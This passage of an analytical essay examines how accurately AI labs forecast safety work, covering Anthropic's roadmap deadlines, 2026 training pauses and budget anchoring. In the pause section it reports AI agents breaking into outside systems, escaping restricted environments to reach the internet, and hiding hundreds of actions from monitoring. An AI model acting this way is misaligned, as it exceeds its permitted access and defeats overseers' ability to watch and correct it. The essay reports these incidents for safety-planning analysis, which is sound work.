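| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done on 30 September |
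| Follow and test Claude's constitution (its principles for the model) | 1 October 2026 | Dropped on 19 October, partly done |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met five of the seven original dates to within about a week, a far better record than the psychology students had in predicting when they would finish their theses. But some of the goals were easy. Choosing a project takes less work than completing one, and Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" of meeting both goals due on 1 April. The company also set the goals itself and judged whether it had met them.

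On 2 April, Anthropic set a goal of finishing the list of extreme security measures in 43 days, but it took 181, about 4.2 times as long. Anthropic attributes the delay to moving the staff and money to a broader security overhaul that it thought would do more good. That may be the whole explanation, but it postponed the goal only ten days before the deadline, when a nearly complete list would have taken little work to finish, so the list was probably well behind schedule or hardly started. The overhaul may also have needed more people than Anthropic expected, in which case a forecasting error about the overhaul delayed the list.

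The company also delivered something different from the original goal. Its staff went beyond a list and built prototypes of isolated computing environments, but they paid little attention to physical security, which the goal had included. The factor of 4.2 therefore compares two different pieces of work.

Anthropic fell short of its goal on Claude's constitution for different reasons. It ran a new check on its training data and reasonably stopped running it routinely after finding that it caught nothing existing reviews had missed. The company also admits that it tested its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. It had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessment that did not involve interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. Yet interpretability became a regular part of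 its assessments, while the testing, which seems to belong to the high-confidence group, fell short.

One estimate in the archive appears to have been too pessimistic. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The plan covers only part of its work, but a planner who assumed that every safety estimate is too low would have adjusted this one in the wrong direction.

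Even careful records can contain mistakes that affect a comparison. The May version of Anthropic's roadmap listed the new deadline for the security list as 15 September in one place and 30 September in another. In July, Anthropic corrected the first date, which it said was a typing error. Anyone who had copied the wrong date would have recorded an overrun of 15 days instead of the real delay of 138 days from the original target.

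Anthropic made a larger change when it introduced the roadmap. It dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and turned some demanding security measures into industry-wide recommendations. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. This policy change should not count as a missed deadline. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original commitment, so a realistic estimate of how far a pause would set the company back might have revealed the problem then.

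### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after AI agents had broken into outside systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score.

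| Work that stopped | Actual length | What the company reported, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The length, on 18 August, after the pause |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date |
| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models in September | 11 days, until 1 October | The end of the pause, on 23 October |
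| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | "Several weeks" | The end of the pause, on 31 August |
| Anthropic: RL in higher-risk environments | "Several weeks" for most | Some environments still paused at the start of September |

The August entries for OpenAI come from the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause, and Reuters and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describe Anthropic's pauses. Neither company seems to have published a planned length for any of these pauses, so they are not evidence that laboratories underestimate how long a pause will last.

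The sequence of events at OpenAI gives some idea of how long its security work took. OpenAI used the two-week pause to harden its research systems but did not claim to have finished, and on 18 August many of its training and evaluation jobs did not yet have the new protections. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training again. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet.

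Anyone who recorded "two weeks" as the time needed to secure a research environment would therefore have far too low a figure. Much of the later work fixed flaws that nobody knew about when the first pause began. The builders of new chemical plants similarly discovered late that they needed extra equipment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also discovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

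The original problem was partly that OpenAI misjudged where it needed protection. It had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and left some other work unmonitored. It believes the safeguards it already used on released products would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it apparently had suitable safeguards but underestimated how widely it had to apply them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that company's main incidents happened because an outside testing environment was misconfigured and gave the models internet access. A safety plan can describe the research accurately and still fail to account for a contractor's error like this one.

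### Why a safety budget might anchor

OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run a model rather than train it). The Superalignment pledge used the same percentage, but engineers can measure how much compute monitoring adds on actual jobs, and OpenAI says the amount varies a lot from one job to another. A pledge of a round share of a company's compute is easy to announce and remember, but the share need not be related to the amount of work.

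Last year's budget can mislead planners in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory monitored a quarter of its inference last year, will monitor all of it this year, and expects total inference to double. Its monitoring bill will be eight times as high. If last year's bill pulls the planner's estimate 40% of the way towards itself on a logarithmic scale, as the anchors did in Løhre's experiments with software developers, the planner will budget for 8^0.6 ≈ 3.5 times last year's bill, which is less than half of this year's cost.

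Nobody has shown that anchoring affects safety budgets in AI laboratories. A budget close to last year's may reflect salaries and contracts that managers cannot quickly change, and may also reflect real information about costs. A company might choose 20% because outsiders can understand it, without believing that it matches the need. Budgets that cluster at 10% or 20%, or that change slowly, would therefore be only weak evidence of anchoring.

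An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could give experienced research managers the same safety project description and task list, randomly tell half of them that the previous budget was $2 million and the other half that it was $20 million, and ask each manager to propose a budget. The previous budget would have to be uninformative, for example because it paid for unrelated work. Higher proposals from the second group would then be evidence of anchoring. Laboratories could also keep the estimates that teams make before seeing any budget figure, and compare them with the final allocation and the eventual cost.

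### When the work is late and AI is early

An error in the work estimate matters more if the date forecast is wrong as well. The safety margin is the time between the end of the work and the arrival of the milestone that makes the work necessary:

margin = (expected months to milestone / speed factor) − (planned months of work × overrun factor).

The speed factor is how many times faster AI progresses than expected. The overrun factor is actual working time divided by planned time. Suppose a laboratory plans 24 months of safety work and expects the milestone in 48 months.

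| Situation | Work takes | Milestone arrives after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| Work overruns by half | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| Progress is 1.5 times as fast | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months |
| Both errors | 36 months | 32 months | −4 months |

The laboratory still finishes in time if it makes only one of these errors, but if it makes both, it finishes four months late, despite starting with a margin as long as the planned project. The project finishes late when the overrun factor multiplied by the speed factor exceeds the ratio of the two original times, which here is 48 / 24 = 2, so two factors of about 1.41 are enough to use up the margin. These numbers are illustrative, but the 50% overrun is close to the 54% that the UK Treasury adds to the duration of equipment and development projects.

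The chance of a shortfall also depends on whether the two errors tend to occur together. If each had a 50% chance, both would occur a quarter of the time if they were independent and half the time if they always occurred together. Anthropic writes that monitoring models, and stopping them from exploiting flaws in their training, become harder as models advance. This is a reason to expect some connection between the errors, because faster progress could increase the amount of safety work needed while reducing the time available for it.

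Anthropic's schedule leaves little room for error. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. Its plan to record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company was already on the roadmap in May 2026 and is due on 1 January 2027. If the work took 50% longer than the time remaining in May 2026, Anthropic would finish around the beginning of May 2027. The broad security overhaul is due on 1 July 2027, so even on schedule it would come after such systems if they arrived in the first three months of the year. But early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic calls plausible, not necessarily the one it thinks most likely.

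### AI assistance and the cost of padding

AI may also shorten the safety work. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into giving forbidden help) took 229 days to develop instead of the planned 316. Anthropic then compared the system with the people it had paid to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards. It matched or beat the best human result in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months.

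A little help of this kind would close the gap in the example. If AI made six of the 36 months of work three times as fast, those six months would take two, and the laboratory would finish after 32 months, when the milestone arrived. If AI made half of the work three times as fast, the laboratory would finish after 24 months, eight months before the milestone. A planner has to check that the original estimate did not already include such help, because some estimates, such as Leike's, do.

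The speed-up is harder to predict for open research problems than for a search with a clear test of success. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude developed ways to correct alignment failures in models, and the company found the results encouraging. But the failures were narrower than those in real products, the tests could only approximate real misbehaviour, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. People also have to review the work of a model whose alignment is in doubt, which takes up some of the time the model saves. Estimates of the time saved should come from measured results, because users' impressions were wrong in METR's first trial.

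If a laboratory with a fixed number of staff adds a 50% allowance to the time reserved for each safety project, it can start only two-thirds as many projects. With that allowance, the budget for the jailbreak search would have been 474 days, more than twice the time the work took. OpenAI reports that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. The delayed research included safety research, though OpenAI moved that to the new systems first.

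A shared reserve wastes less than separate reserves for each project, because managers can give it to whichever project runs into trouble. It works better for compute than for time, because a laboratory can move spare chips to a late project within days, but new researchers need months to learn the work and some experiments cannot run in parallel. Projects that must finish before a particular model is trained or released therefore need slack in their own schedules, and starting them earlier is the surest way to provide it.
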